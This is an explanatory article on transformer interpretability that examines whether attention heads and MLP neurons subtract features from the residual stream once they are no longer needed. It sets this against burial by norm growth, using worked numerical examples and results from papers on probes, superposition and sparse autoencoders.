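# Do attention heads and neurons in transformer language models erase features that later layers no longer need?

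## What would it mean for a transformer to erase a feature?

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and at every position the model computes a score for each token that might follow. ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants run on models of this kind. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. All the heads and MLPs share one running total per position, called the residual stream. It starts as a vector the model looks up for the token, every head and MLP adds a vector to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final sum.

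The architecture has no step that resets the running sum of layer outputs or discards part of it. A vector that layer 2 adds is still in the sum at layer 40, even if only layer 3 used it, unless a later component adds its negative. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what computations neural networks learn, have not settled whether trained models contain components that do this, or whether they do it because the vector is no longer needed.

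### The running sum and the parts that add to it

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ in a form equivalent to this:

x_ℓ = x_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_ℓ + M_ℓ)

Here x_0 is the token's starting vector (its embedding), A_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and M_k is what the MLP of layer k adds. Each position in the text has its own x.

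An attention head does two separable things. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to 1 and fix how strongly the present position draws on itself and on each earlier position. It also applies a fixed matrix, the value-output map W_OV, to the stream vectors it draws on. At position i the head adds

a_i1 W_OV x_1 + a_i2 W_OV x_2 + … + a_ii W_OV x_i

where the a's are the attention weights. The pattern settles where information comes from, and the map settles what the head picks up there and in which direction it puts the result. W_OV is the product of a matrix that squeezes x down to the head's own dimension, often 64, and another that expands the result back. A single head therefore only touches a thin slice of a stream that has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

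An MLP layer is a collection of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives each neuron's contribution to the stream x as g(w_in · x) w_out. The dot product of the input weights w_in with x measures how much of that direction is present in the stream. The activation function g transforms this number (ReLU, the classic choice, turns negative numbers into zero), and the neuron adds its output weights w_out, multiplied by the result, to the stream. Llama, Gemma and other recent models use gated neurons, in which the output of g is also multiplied by the dot product of x with a second input vector. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all called "components", and they are usually said to "read" input from the stream and "write" output to it.

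Layer normalisation rescales x to a standard size before each attention layer and each MLP layer, so no component receives the raw sum. The original version first subtracts the mean of the entries, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, only divides by the root mean square. Most of this operation is a fixed linear map that researchers can fold into the neighbouring weights, but the division remains. It makes a component respond to the size of a feature relative to everything else in the stream, which matters for distinguishing erasure from effects that resemble it.

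An unembedding matrix turns the final x into one score per token, called a logit, by taking the dot product of x with that token's vector. If the final normalisation is held fixed, the logit is a sum with one term for each component, because x is a sum. Reading off a component's term is called direct logit attribution, and it relies on the assumption that what the component wrote is still there at the end.

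Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations whose activation predicts some concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. They leave the structure's shape open, but most methods take it to be a direction, so the stream "contains" the feature to the extent that x points that way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory, distinguishes a component, which is a place in the architecture, from a feature, which is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. This distinction is easy to lose in the experimental literature. We can track the output vector of head 2 in layer 0 without knowing what it represents, but to claim that the model erased a feature, we must first identify that feature.

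### The conjecture of 2021

A component can erase a signal from the residual stream by adding a term that cancels it. Many researchers nevertheless treat the stream as a perfect record of earlier signals. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes to make models safer by rescaling the weights of selected components, states that whatever signal a component introduces "is preserved and propagated to all downstream layers". If a later term cancels the signal, this is correct only in the sense that the original term remains in the sum, and later layers can no longer read the signal.

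Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic allowed for erasure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the paper that popularized the residual-stream view. They wrote that information persists in a subspace of the stream "unless another layer actively deletes it". They compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and expected them to be in high demand because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Perhaps because of this demand, they had seen hints that some neurons and heads perform "memory management" by reading what another layer has written and writing out the negative version.

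Both hints of erasure came from weights. Some neurons had input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity, meaning that the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. This suggests deletion because such a neuron can subtract what it reads. For example, a ReLU neuron might have input weights w_in = u, where u has length 1, and output weights w_out = −cu for some positive number c. If the residual stream contains αu, with α positive, the neuron reads α and adds −cαu, leaving (1 − c)αu. When c = 1, this removes the component completely. But the cosine is −1 for any c, so it doesn't show how much the neuron removes. When c = 0.1, the neuron removes only a tenth of the component.

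For attention heads, the sign of erasure was a value-output map W_OV with large negative eigenvalues, in a head that attends mostly to the current token. An eigenvector v of W_OV is a direction that the map only scales, reversing it if λ is negative, so W_OV v = λv. When the residual stream at a position contains v and the head puts nearly all its attention on that position, the head adds λv, leaving (1 + λ)v. If λ is −1, nothing remains of the feature. If λ is −0.5, half remains, and if λ is −2, the feature's sign is reversed. Attention to the current token matters because a head that attends to another position subtracts that position's content from the current one, which cancels something only if both positions contain the same vector.

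Eigenvalues are a rough guide, as Elhage and colleagues knew from using positive ones to find heads that copy tokens. Because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the score of a token it supposedly copies. Likewise, a matrix whose eigenvalues are all negative can strengthen a feature it supposedly deletes. Layer normalisation also changes which eigenvalue gives full removal. The head reads x divided by some number σ, so the remainder is (1 + λ/σ)v, and if σ is 5, only an eigenvalue of −5 removes v completely. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, avoid this problem by differentiating a whole layer instead of analysing its weights. They measure how the layer's output changes when its input shifts slightly by Δ. If the output changes by λΔ, the stream changes by Δ + λΔ in total, so an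 eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer removes exactly the shift Δ.

The 2021 paper cautions that the neurons and heads showing these two signs might be generic mechanisms for clearing memory, or might delete information only in some cases. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron that illustrates the difference. Suppose its input and output weights lie in opposite directions along an axis that represents "the next word is *review*", and its gate responds to "the next word is a verb". When the model predicts a verb, the neuron removes *review* from the residual stream. Otherwise it mostly leaves *review* unchanged, though it adds a little when the gate value is slightly negative. The input and output weights alone would suggest that this neuron's role is deletion, but its behavior looks more like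 settling which word comes next than freeing space.

The original observation does not deserve much weight. The paper's main toy models have attention layers but no MLPs, so the evidence about neurons must come from other models; the contribution statement credits Nelson Elhage with finding it. Elhage et al. described the evidence as hints, and Gerstner and Schütze remark that Elhage et al. did not follow up on the idea.

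Erasure is at least possible. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a theoretical paper on what transformers of a given depth can compute, needs to overwrite stored values and proves that an MLP layer can do the first step, erasing the old value. If a known block of the stream's entries holds a vector φ of length 1, there is a layer that reads φ and writes −φ, leaving zeros. A less direct construction removes vectors of other lengths, provided that an earlier layer wrote them into blank entries. A second copy of that layer, with every sign flipped, reads the rest of the stream and adds the exact negative of what the first copy wrote. Both proofs choose the weights by hand, so they don't show whether training ever finds such weights.

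### Write, use, subtract

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, turned the conjecture into a testable definition. Erasure happens within a single forward pass, which is one run of the model on one text. A writer adds its output to the stream, and later components read and use it. Then an eraser, also a head, a neuron or an MLP layer, reads the output and writes its negative, so that little of it remains.

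To measure how much remains they use the projection ratio. For two vectors a and b,

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is the proportion of b that is present in a. Take a stream with three dimensions that starts at (3, 0, 0), and a writer that adds b = (0, 2, 0). The stream is now (3, 2, 0). Its dot product with b is 4, the squared length of b is also 4, and the ratio is 1: all of b is there. Some layers later a component adds −0.9b, which is (0, −1.8, 0). The stream becomes (3, 0.2, 0), the dot product falls to 0.4, and the ratio to 0.1. The formula also works on the eraser's own output, where it gives −0.9, and this is how one finds out which component did the removing.

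The ratio can be misleading when b carries more than one feature. Suppose the writer had added (0, 2, 0.5), with a large feature in the second entry and a small one in the third, and a later component had removed only the large one. The ratio would drop to about 0.06, which looks like near-total erasure, even though the small feature would remain unchanged in the stream.

Several other things can happen to b that resemble erasure or are also called that. Each row below starts from the same (3, 0, 0), and all but the last use the same writer.

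| What happens | What a later component adds | Stream afterwards | Projection ratio onto b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | (0, −1.8, 0) | (3, 0.2, 0) | 0.1 |
| Burial | (9, 0, 0) | (12, 2, 0) | 1 |
| Move to another direction | (0, −2, 2) | (3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Prediction suppression | (0, 0, −2) | (3, 2, −2) | 1 |
| Concept erasure by researchers | nothing; the writer's weights have changed | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |

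A feature is buried when the rest of the stream grows, as it tends to do with depth in real models. No component has subtracted the feature, and the ratio stays at 1. But later components read the stream after normalisation, and RMSNorm gives the second entry a value of 0.96 before the growth and 0.28 after it. A component with input weights about 3.4 times as large would recover the original reading. Burial is easy to confuse with erasure in studies that measure cosine similarity between the stream and b, because the cosine falls in both cases.

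In the third row, the projection ratio is misleading. It falls to 0, but the 2 that the writer put in the second entry has only moved to the third, where a component can still read it in full. This may be common. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) confirms an earlier finding by Oskin that the residual stream rotates from depth to depth almost like a rigid body. If everything rotates together, the ratio onto any fixed early vector will fall even though no information is lost. A feature can also survive after one copy of it is cleared because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a direction that steers some behaviour need not be the only place where the model represents the concept behind it.

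Prediction suppression means lowering the score of a token that the model would otherwise predict. Suppose a token has the unembedding vector (0, 1, 1), and its logit is 2 after the writer has acted. A component that adds (0, 0, −2) brings the logit down to 0 but leaves all of b in the stream, so it suppresses the prediction without erasing b. If the suppressing component happens to write along −b, it does both. The geometry alone then can't show whether the component is withdrawing a guess about the next token or removing an intermediate result that later layers no longer need. Telling these apart requires knowing what b was used for.

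The last row concerns what the word "erasure" means. In much of the literature, "concept erasure" is an operation that researchers perform on a model from outside. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which aims to remove knowledge from models, includes a standard version that replaces a weight matrix W with W − (Wf)fᵀ, where f is a direction of length 1. After this edit, the matrix can no longer write anything along f. In the example, b then never enters the stream, so no component can use it. When a model erases its own feature, b enters the stream and is used before the model cancels it, and the weights don't change. "Erasure" can also mean that a model loses information during further training, which is the subject of *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026).

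### What a full demonstration has to show

The definition sets a demanding standard of proof, because it includes a reason for the subtraction as well as the subtraction itself.

A researcher first has to show that the feature is gone. A projection ratio near 0 is the natural start, and it rules out burial. It is not sufficient, because the same information could remain in other directions, as in the third row. The researcher also has to look for it there, for instance by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover it from the whole residual stream after the supposed erasure.

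The removal must also depend on the feature having been written. A component that added (0, −1.8, 0) on every input would produce the same ratio of 0.1 in the example, but it would not be erasing b, because its output doesn't depend on what the stream contains. Janiak and colleagues separate the two cases by subtracting the writer's output from the suspected eraser's input, while leaving it in the stream and in the input to every other component. A true eraser then stops writing along −b, so b survives in the stream with a ratio close to 1, whereas a constant component's output doesn't change. They ran this test on attention heads in GELU-4L, a four-layer model, and found that most of the removal depended on the writer.

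The hardest thing to show is that no later layer needed the feature. Once b has been erased, no later layer can use it, so the fact that none does is not evidence that b was superfluous. A more informative experiment is to restore b after the eraser has acted and measure how the prediction changes. If the prediction improves, later layers had a use for b, and removing it hurt the prediction. If the prediction doesn't change, that supports the claim that b was superfluous, although it leaves open what the model gained by removing it. If the prediction gets worse, some later component reads that direction and b interferes with it. This would be expected if other components had taken over the space, so restoring b can do a good deal of damage even when no later layer needed it.

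A model also doesn't necessarily erase a feature that later layers no longer need. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies small transformers that sort sequences, and subtracts the first attention layer's output from the residual stream right after the next MLP has read it. Keeping that output in the stream adds nothing to the decision beyond what the MLP has already encoded, yet the models had left it there.

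Restoring b could also make the prediction worse because b was wrong from the start, which is why "use" belongs in the definition. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer may write several candidate features and the next may remove the wrong ones. In their example, at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, with more context, might keep only "million". They present this as a framework and did not test it directly. If it is right, the removed features never served any purpose. To distinguish this from removing a feature that is no longer needed, one must show that the model does worse when b is withheld from the components that read it before the subtraction.

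## Would a transformer gain anything by erasing?

Erasing a feature after its last use could make other features easier to read, but it wouldn't save memory, because the residual stream has the same number of entries whatever they contain. Features share those entries, and language models seem to represent far more features than their streams have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other, so a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. On this view, an old feature adds noise to every later reading until some component removes it.

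### The cost of sharing dimensions

Sharing dimensions measurably worsens some predictions in a one-layer transformer trained for Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model's stream has 256 dimensions, which carry the connections between 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), 4,096 MLP features and 4,096 possible next tokens. When the current token is "IN", the strongest direct connection raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. But most connections hardly matter, since deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.01 nats. Studying a one-layer model also can't show how much an old feature disturbs layers far above it.

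A short calculation gives an idea of the size of that disturbance. Let each feature have a direction φ of length 1. Suppose the stream contains a feature f of size a, which some component needs, and k stale features of sizes s_1 to s_k. A component that reads f by taking the dot product with φ_f gets

φ_f · x = a + s_1(φ_f · φ_1) + … + s_k(φ_f · φ_k)

If the directions were at right angles, every term after a would be zero. With random directions in d dimensions, each overlap φ_f · φ_i is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that the overlaps stay within logarithmic factors of this size even when the number of directions is a large power of d. Because the signs are random, k stale features of size s add noise of about s√(k/d).

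GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often study, has 768 dimensions. In a space that size, one stale feature of size 1 adds noise of about 0.036 when a component reads another feature. A hundred of them add 0.36, which is a lot if the feature the component needs also has size 1. Erasing one of the hundred barely helps, because the noise falls from 0.361 to 0.359. To halve the noise, the model must erase 75. A single stale feature of size 10 makes as much noise as a hundred of size 1, so erasing it would help as much as erasing all hundred. The interference argument is therefore a reason to expect erasers for a few large features, or components that clear many directions at once, but it gives little reason to expect a dedicated neuron for each small feature.

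On these assumptions, erasing does negligible harm to other features. A component that removes everything along one direction shrinks a feature with an overlap of 1/√d by a fraction 1/d, or about 0.13% in GPT-2 small. The main drawback is that the neuron or head can't do something else. Instead of relying on erasure, a later component can have input weights at right angles to the stale directions that would disturb it most. But it can't avoid all of them when there are more features than dimensions, and each component has to learn to avoid them separately, whereas one eraser helps every component that reads after it.

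Some of the clutter may never have been useful. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights represents, for every pair of its input features, whether both are present. They infer that a probe may find a concept that the network doesn't use.

### Clearing noise without removing features

The theory of computation in superposition is about how a network can compute with more features than it has neurons. The main difficulty is noise, which is usually handled by means other than erasing features.

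Hänni and colleagues build networks that imitate circuits of AND and OR gates, with features that are either 0 or 1. One layer can compute many gates at once, with a small error in each output. Each layer passes its errors to the next, and over many layers the error can grow exponentially. To prevent this, they add a correction layer after each computing layer, which doubles the depth. A correction layer reads each feature, writes +1 or −1 to a set of neurons assigned to that feature, and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A neuron that has drifted from 1 to 1.2 returns to 1. The method works as long as the drift is less than a third.

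Rounding removes the noise and keeps the features. The correction layer preserves a feature with the value 1 whether or not later layers need it. These networks have no residual stream, so each layer's output replaces the previous one, and a feature survives only if the next layer writes it again. Forgetting a feature takes no extra step in these networks, while a transformer has to subtract it. If a transformer used correction layers, they would have to add −0.2 to bring 1.2 back to 1. A component that writes the negative of something in the stream may therefore be clearing noise around a feature that it leaves in place.

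Bushnaq and Mendel extended the approach from gates to whole networks with a residual stream in *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They pack many small networks, each with its own narrow stream, into random subspaces of one wide stream. When one small network has no input but others do, the idle network's weights still read nonzero values, and this interference limits how many networks fit. They manage the interference by widening the stream and the MLPs rather than by erasing anything.

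*Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects their error calculation for several layers, for networks without a residual stream. Suppose T small networks of width d share a large one of width D, and z of them are active at a time. Without any suppression, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. For T = 10,000, d = 4 and D = 10,000 this factor is 2, so the noise soon overwhelms the signal. The corrected construction uses the flat part of the ReLU function, so that a neuron that serves only inactive networks stays at zero and passes no noise on. The error at layer l is then about √((l − 1)zTd²/D²). With five active networks, this is 0.09 at layer 2 and 0.27 at layer 10, leaving out constant factors. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded weights, and according to a reply in the discussion below it, the updated version works when Td²/D² is below 0.004. The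 example above meets that condition, but according to the same reply, networks that meet it and are small enough to run on a laptop have little room for superposition.

These results support erasure only indirectly. The number z counts only the networks that are currently active, because the architecture has no residual stream and finished networks leave nothing behind. In a transformer that never erased, the output of every finished circuit would remain, so z would in effect keep growing with depth. Erasing those outputs would limit that growth. This is an inference from the formula, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* only remarks that its results carry over to residual streams if the small networks are embedded differently.

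The same work describes a pattern that could be mistaken for erasure. Two neurons can together produce f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1 and so suppresses noise in both ranges. The second neuron cancels part of the first's output, but this only limits the pair's response and doesn't remove any earlier feature.

It isn't clear to what extent training produces such solutions. A co-author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* trained toy models with a single computing layer and found that the circuits connected to only a few neurons once she added noise to the inputs, as the theory predicts. She calls the work preliminary. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that the constructions generally rely on sparse weights, whereas its own toy model of the AND problem has dense circuits.

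### A construction that clears its own stream

Merrill and Sabharwal needed the erasing layers in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* because they study looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. On the second pass, the entries where each layer is about to write still hold its output from the first pass, and the layer would add its new value to the old one. An ordinary transformer can avoid this by having different layers write to different places. A looped transformer uses the same weights on every pass, so it has to reset its intermediate values to zero.

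Normalisation makes erasing harder. Suppose a layer has stored the number 7 in a single entry of the stream. A later layer that normalises this entry by itself reads 1, because normalising keeps only the sign. If it subtracts what it reads, 6 is left over. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this by storing a number z as the four entries (z, 1, −z, −1), divided by their length. For z = 7 the length is 10, which gives (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, −0.1). The entries average to zero and the vector already has length 1, so normalising only multiplies it by a fixed factor, which the weights can compensate for.

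To erase the number, the MLP layer then only has to add (−0.7, −0.1, 0.7, 0.1). A ReLU neuron can't output a negative value, so the layer can use two neurons per entry, one for positive values and one for negative values. All eight neurons then have output weights that point exactly opposite to their input weights, the sign of erasure that Elhage and colleagues had noticed in trained models. If other neurons in the same layer write a new value to these entries, the model has overwritten the old one.

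The construction for vectors of other lengths never reads the vector it removes, because it computes the same vector again from the rest of the stream. If an experimenter runs the causal test that Janiak and colleagues use, taking the writer's output out of this layer's input, the layer still writes the exact negative. The test would therefore group the layer with components whose output doesn't depend on the writer, even though the layer removes the vector completely on every input.

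A procedure for checking whether two numbers are equal writes a temporary value, uses it and then subtracts it. For the numbers 5 and 3, attention heads write the difference, 2, to a temporary entry. The MLP in the same layer uses the sign of that difference to write the answer, 0 for "not equal". The next layer computes the difference in the opposite order, −2, and adds it to the entry, which returns the entry to zero. The construction for dividing whole numbers uses the last of its seven layers for this kind of cleanup. To check whether a text fits a pattern, the looped model combines neighbouring results in pairs. In each round, it replaces one member of each pair with the combined result and sets the other to zero.

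The proofs rely on transformers that, unlike ordinary ones, attend only to the highest-scoring positions and have a mask in each layer that selects the entries it normalises. The mask matters most for erasure, since a layer in a standard model normalises the whole stream. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers without loops on a pattern-recognition task and found that the depth needed grew with the logarithm of the text's length, as the theory predicts. That result doesn't show whether the trained models clear intermediate values.

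### Fading without subtraction

The rival account, burial, is that a transformer doesn't need to erase old features because they become small relative to the growing residual stream. In measurements on dozens of prompts, the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grew by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, an untouched feature loses half its relative size in 16 layers. The steady growth runs roughly from layer 5 to layer 41, and over those 36 layers the feature would fall to about 21% of its original relative size. If the growth held for all 48 layers, the stream would become 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3 times as long and the feature would fall to about 12%.

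According to this account, models bury old features under larger new ones because this doesn't require the precision that subtraction does. Normalisation divides the stream by a number σ before a component reads it, so the component must multiply its reading of a feature by −σ to cancel it. Its weights are fixed, but σ varies with the text. A component built for σ = 50 removes all of the feature when σ is 50. At σ = 60 it leaves 17%, and at σ = 40 it overshoots and leaves −25%.

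The weights of GPT-2 XL partly fit this explanation. If each layer added a vector of the same length, the norm would grow with the square root of the number of layers for vectors in unrelated directions, and only linearly for perfectly aligned ones. Exponential growth therefore requires later layers to write larger vectors. The attention heads' value-output maps grow at about the same rate as the attention layers' actual outputs, and the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 give exponentially larger outputs with depth even for random inputs of a fixed size. These measurements don't show why the model learned to write larger vectors in later layers, and doing so could serve a purpose unrelated to old features.

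Subtraction can't always be that hard. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the norm falls in later layers, which is only possible if what those layers add points partly against what is already there. The norm also rises and then falls at the first position in GPT-2 XL, where the model always sees the same start token and nothing before it. Fixed weights can subtract accurately when σ is predictable, as it is at that position.

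Newer measurements all show norms growing, but by very different amounts. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyses. Over those layers, an untouched feature would keep 23%, 67% and 23% of its relative size, so growth alone would not bury old features in Gemma-2-2B. The paper also gives growth per layer as 11%, 8% and 33%. At 33% per layer, the stream becomes 4.4 times as long in about five layers, so the Qwen figures can't describe steady growth through all 36 layers of that model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) states that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude between the input embeddings and the final layers. It also cites a result that the standard residual sum forces norms to grow linearly with the number of layers, not exponentially. A thousandfold increase would shrink a feature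 in the token's embedding to 0.1% of its relative size, but a feature written halfway through the model might hardly fade if most of the growth came before it.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth in the stream's norm can also leave late layers with little influence, because an update that would substantially turn a short stream vector has little effect on a long one. Its redesigned architecture makes each layer's contribution independent of the norm, and this lowered the training loss, most of all in the deepest models. That is some evidence against the idea that models need a growing norm to get rid of old features. It isn't decisive, because turning a vector of fixed length towards a new direction also shrinks what it contained before.

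### What the two accounts predict

After normalisation, the size of a vector b in the stream x is proportional to PR(x, b) · ‖b‖/‖x‖, where PR is the projection ratio. Erasure lowers PR(x, b), and burial lowers ‖b‖/‖x‖. In the table, a component in layer 10 writes a vector of length 10 into a stream of length 100, which then grows by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL. In the erasure columns, a component in layer 20 removes 90% of the vector.

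| After layer | Projection ratio, erasure | Projection ratio, burial | Relative size, erasure | Relative size, burial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 would require a subtraction; stays at 1 | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |

If a feature is only buried, its relative size should decline smoothly as the norm grows, at the same rate, and its projection ratio should stay near 1. If the feature is erased, both should drop in the layers where the eraser acts. A small relative size at the last layer is consistent with either explanation.

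The ratio varies more in practice than in the table, because later outputs overlap with b by chance. By layer 40, the vectors written since layer 10 have a combined length of about 360. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, a random vector of that length has a typical component of 9 along any given direction, while b has length 10. On a single text, the projection ratio of a buried vector could easily be 0.1 or 1.9 even if no later head or neuron responded to it. Averaging over a hundred independent texts would reduce this spread from 0.9 to 0.09.

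Erasure and burial can also occur together. A feature interferes most soon after a component writes it, while it is still large compared with the stream. By layer 40, burial has already reduced that interference by nearly three-quarters. So if models erase features to reduce interference, the components that erase them should mostly be a few layers after the ones that write them.

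## Do features disappear from the residual stream as depth increases?

By most measures, a language model's residual stream gradually loses information about the current token as it passes through the layers. Researchers had observed this before Elhage and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that some components delete information.

### Forgetting the input token

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained six-layer transformers with 512-dimensional residual streams on the same data but with different objectives. One model predicted the next token, another (a masked language model) restored hidden or replaced tokens, and the third encoded sentences for translation.

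They then estimated the mutual information between the stream vector at each position and the token there, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the token. This is hard to estimate for 512-dimensional vectors, so they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and measured the mutual information between cluster and token.

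In the next-token model, this information fell with depth. It fell less in the translation model, which needs the identity of the source tokens to translate them. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the token at that position. Voita and colleagues got nearly the same curves from a second test, in which they mixed the vectors of each of 100 words with those of similar words (such as "is", "are", "was" and "were") and counted how many of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The next-token model also lost information about the preceding token and about position while it gained information about the next token.

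They explain these curves with the information bottleneck, the theory that a network learns to keep what helps predict its output and discard the rest. This is close to the idea that models erase what later layers don't need, but it doesn't require any component to subtract anything. Clusters and nearest neighbours depend on the distances between vectors, and the largest features contribute most to those distances. Suppose "is" and "was" differ by a vector of length 2, and later layers add context features that differ by 20 from one sentence to another. The nearest neighbours of a vector for "is" will then come from similar contexts, whichever verb they contain, even though the full difference of 2 remains.

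The recovery in the masked model shows that a low reading doesn't always mean the information is permanently lost. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructs the token's identity from other positions in the sentence. The identity could instead have stayed at its own position, encoded too weakly to affect the clusters, until the last layers amplified it.

### Words that swallow their tokens

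The loss is much more abrupt at the end of a word or name that spans several tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b using linear probes, which multiply the stream vector by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. For each layer, they trained separate probes on 428,000 tokens of varied text to predict the current token, the next one and each of the three before it.

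They tested the probes on the subjects of factual statements, such as "Star Wars", and kept only the statements that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b). At "Wars", the probes' accuracy for both "Wars" and "Star" dropped sharply in the early layers. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a subject. When the subject was a single token, the probes still predicted the token before it with nearly 100% accuracy. The last tokens of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", showed the same sharp drop. On general text, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell gradually.

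Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. Another explanation they considered, that the probes saw too few names in training, seems less likely. It should have lowered the probes' accuracy on the first and middle tokens of names as well, and the sequences in names were about as rare in the probes' training data as the other test sequences.

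It is harder to rule out that the model moves a token's identity to other directions only at the end of a word. Each probe reads the identity from the same directions at every position, so a probe trained on general text would miss such a move. Training a separate probe on the last tokens of words would help distinguish it from a real loss.

They also built a score to find such sequences automatically. It averages how far the probes' probability for the correct tokens falls between layers 1 and 9, counting falls for tokens before the sequence as negative. In Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences found this way in Wikipedia were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama-3-8b. In another collection of text, the highest-scoring sequence for Llama-2-7b was "lower case", with a score of 0.74. It has three tokens, so falls for tokens within the sequence can contribute at most 4/7,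 or 0.57. The rest must come from the probes getting better at predicting tokens before the sequence, which means that these positions gained information about earlier text while losing information about their own tokens.

Even if information about "Star" disappeared completely at "Wars", an attention head in a later layer could still retrieve it from the position of "Star", where it remains much more readable.

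### Following features between dictionaries

Probes can only test for features that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions d_1, d_2, …, usually many more than the stream has dimensions, and approximates each stream vector as

x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + constant

where only a few of the z's are nonzero for any given x. Researchers usually train one SAE per layer, and nothing in the training links a feature in one dictionary to a feature in the next. The simplest way to match them is to take each direction in one dictionary and find the direction in the other with the highest cosine similarity. Other methods compare when the features are active, or pair up the two dictionaries one to one.

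In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a feature as changed if no feature in the next layer's dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with it.

| Transition | Features without a match, GPT-2 small | Features without a match, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | under 5% |

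The dictionaries change most in the earliest layers, which fits the loss of token identity there. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the features that respond to a single word are in layer 0. In Gemma-2-2B, almost every feature after the first few layers has a match in the next layer.

That figure is only limited evidence that features persist. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are 73 degrees apart. Dictionaries also include any feature that occurs somewhere in a large body of text. If a model writes a feature in layer 5 and erases it in layer 6, but writes it again in layer 6 on other texts, both layers' dictionaries will contain it. The match rate can therefore be high even if the model erases many features on individual texts.

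A missing match is also weak evidence that a feature has disappeared, because two dictionaries for the same layer often contain different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Some features have a close counterpart in the other dictionary, but others are "orphans" whose best match is largely unrelated. Feature loss can't explain these orphans, since both dictionaries describe the same vectors.

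*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The features that fail to reappear are concentrated in subspaces that do reappear, so the SAEs often find the same subspace and divide it up differently. For example, one dictionary might describe a 16-dimensional subspace with 16 directions at right angles to each other. Another might use 16 other directions in that subspace, each of which has a cosine of 0.25 or −0.25 with every direction in the first dictionary. At a cosine threshold of 0.3, all 16 features would seem to have vanished, although the two dictionaries can represent exactly the same vectors.

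Cho and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters in practice. They also compared the 50 most important directions of neighbouring dictionaries as a group, using an alignment score that equals 1 when both sets span the same space. In GPT-2 small, the alignment is above 0.9 after the first transition, even though 30–40% of the individual features lack a match. In Gemma-2-2B, it averages only 0.51 in the later layers, even though nearly all features there have a match. Both measures show a large change at the first transition, where the alignment is 0.26 in GPT-2 small and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B, so that change is probably not just an artefact of matching.

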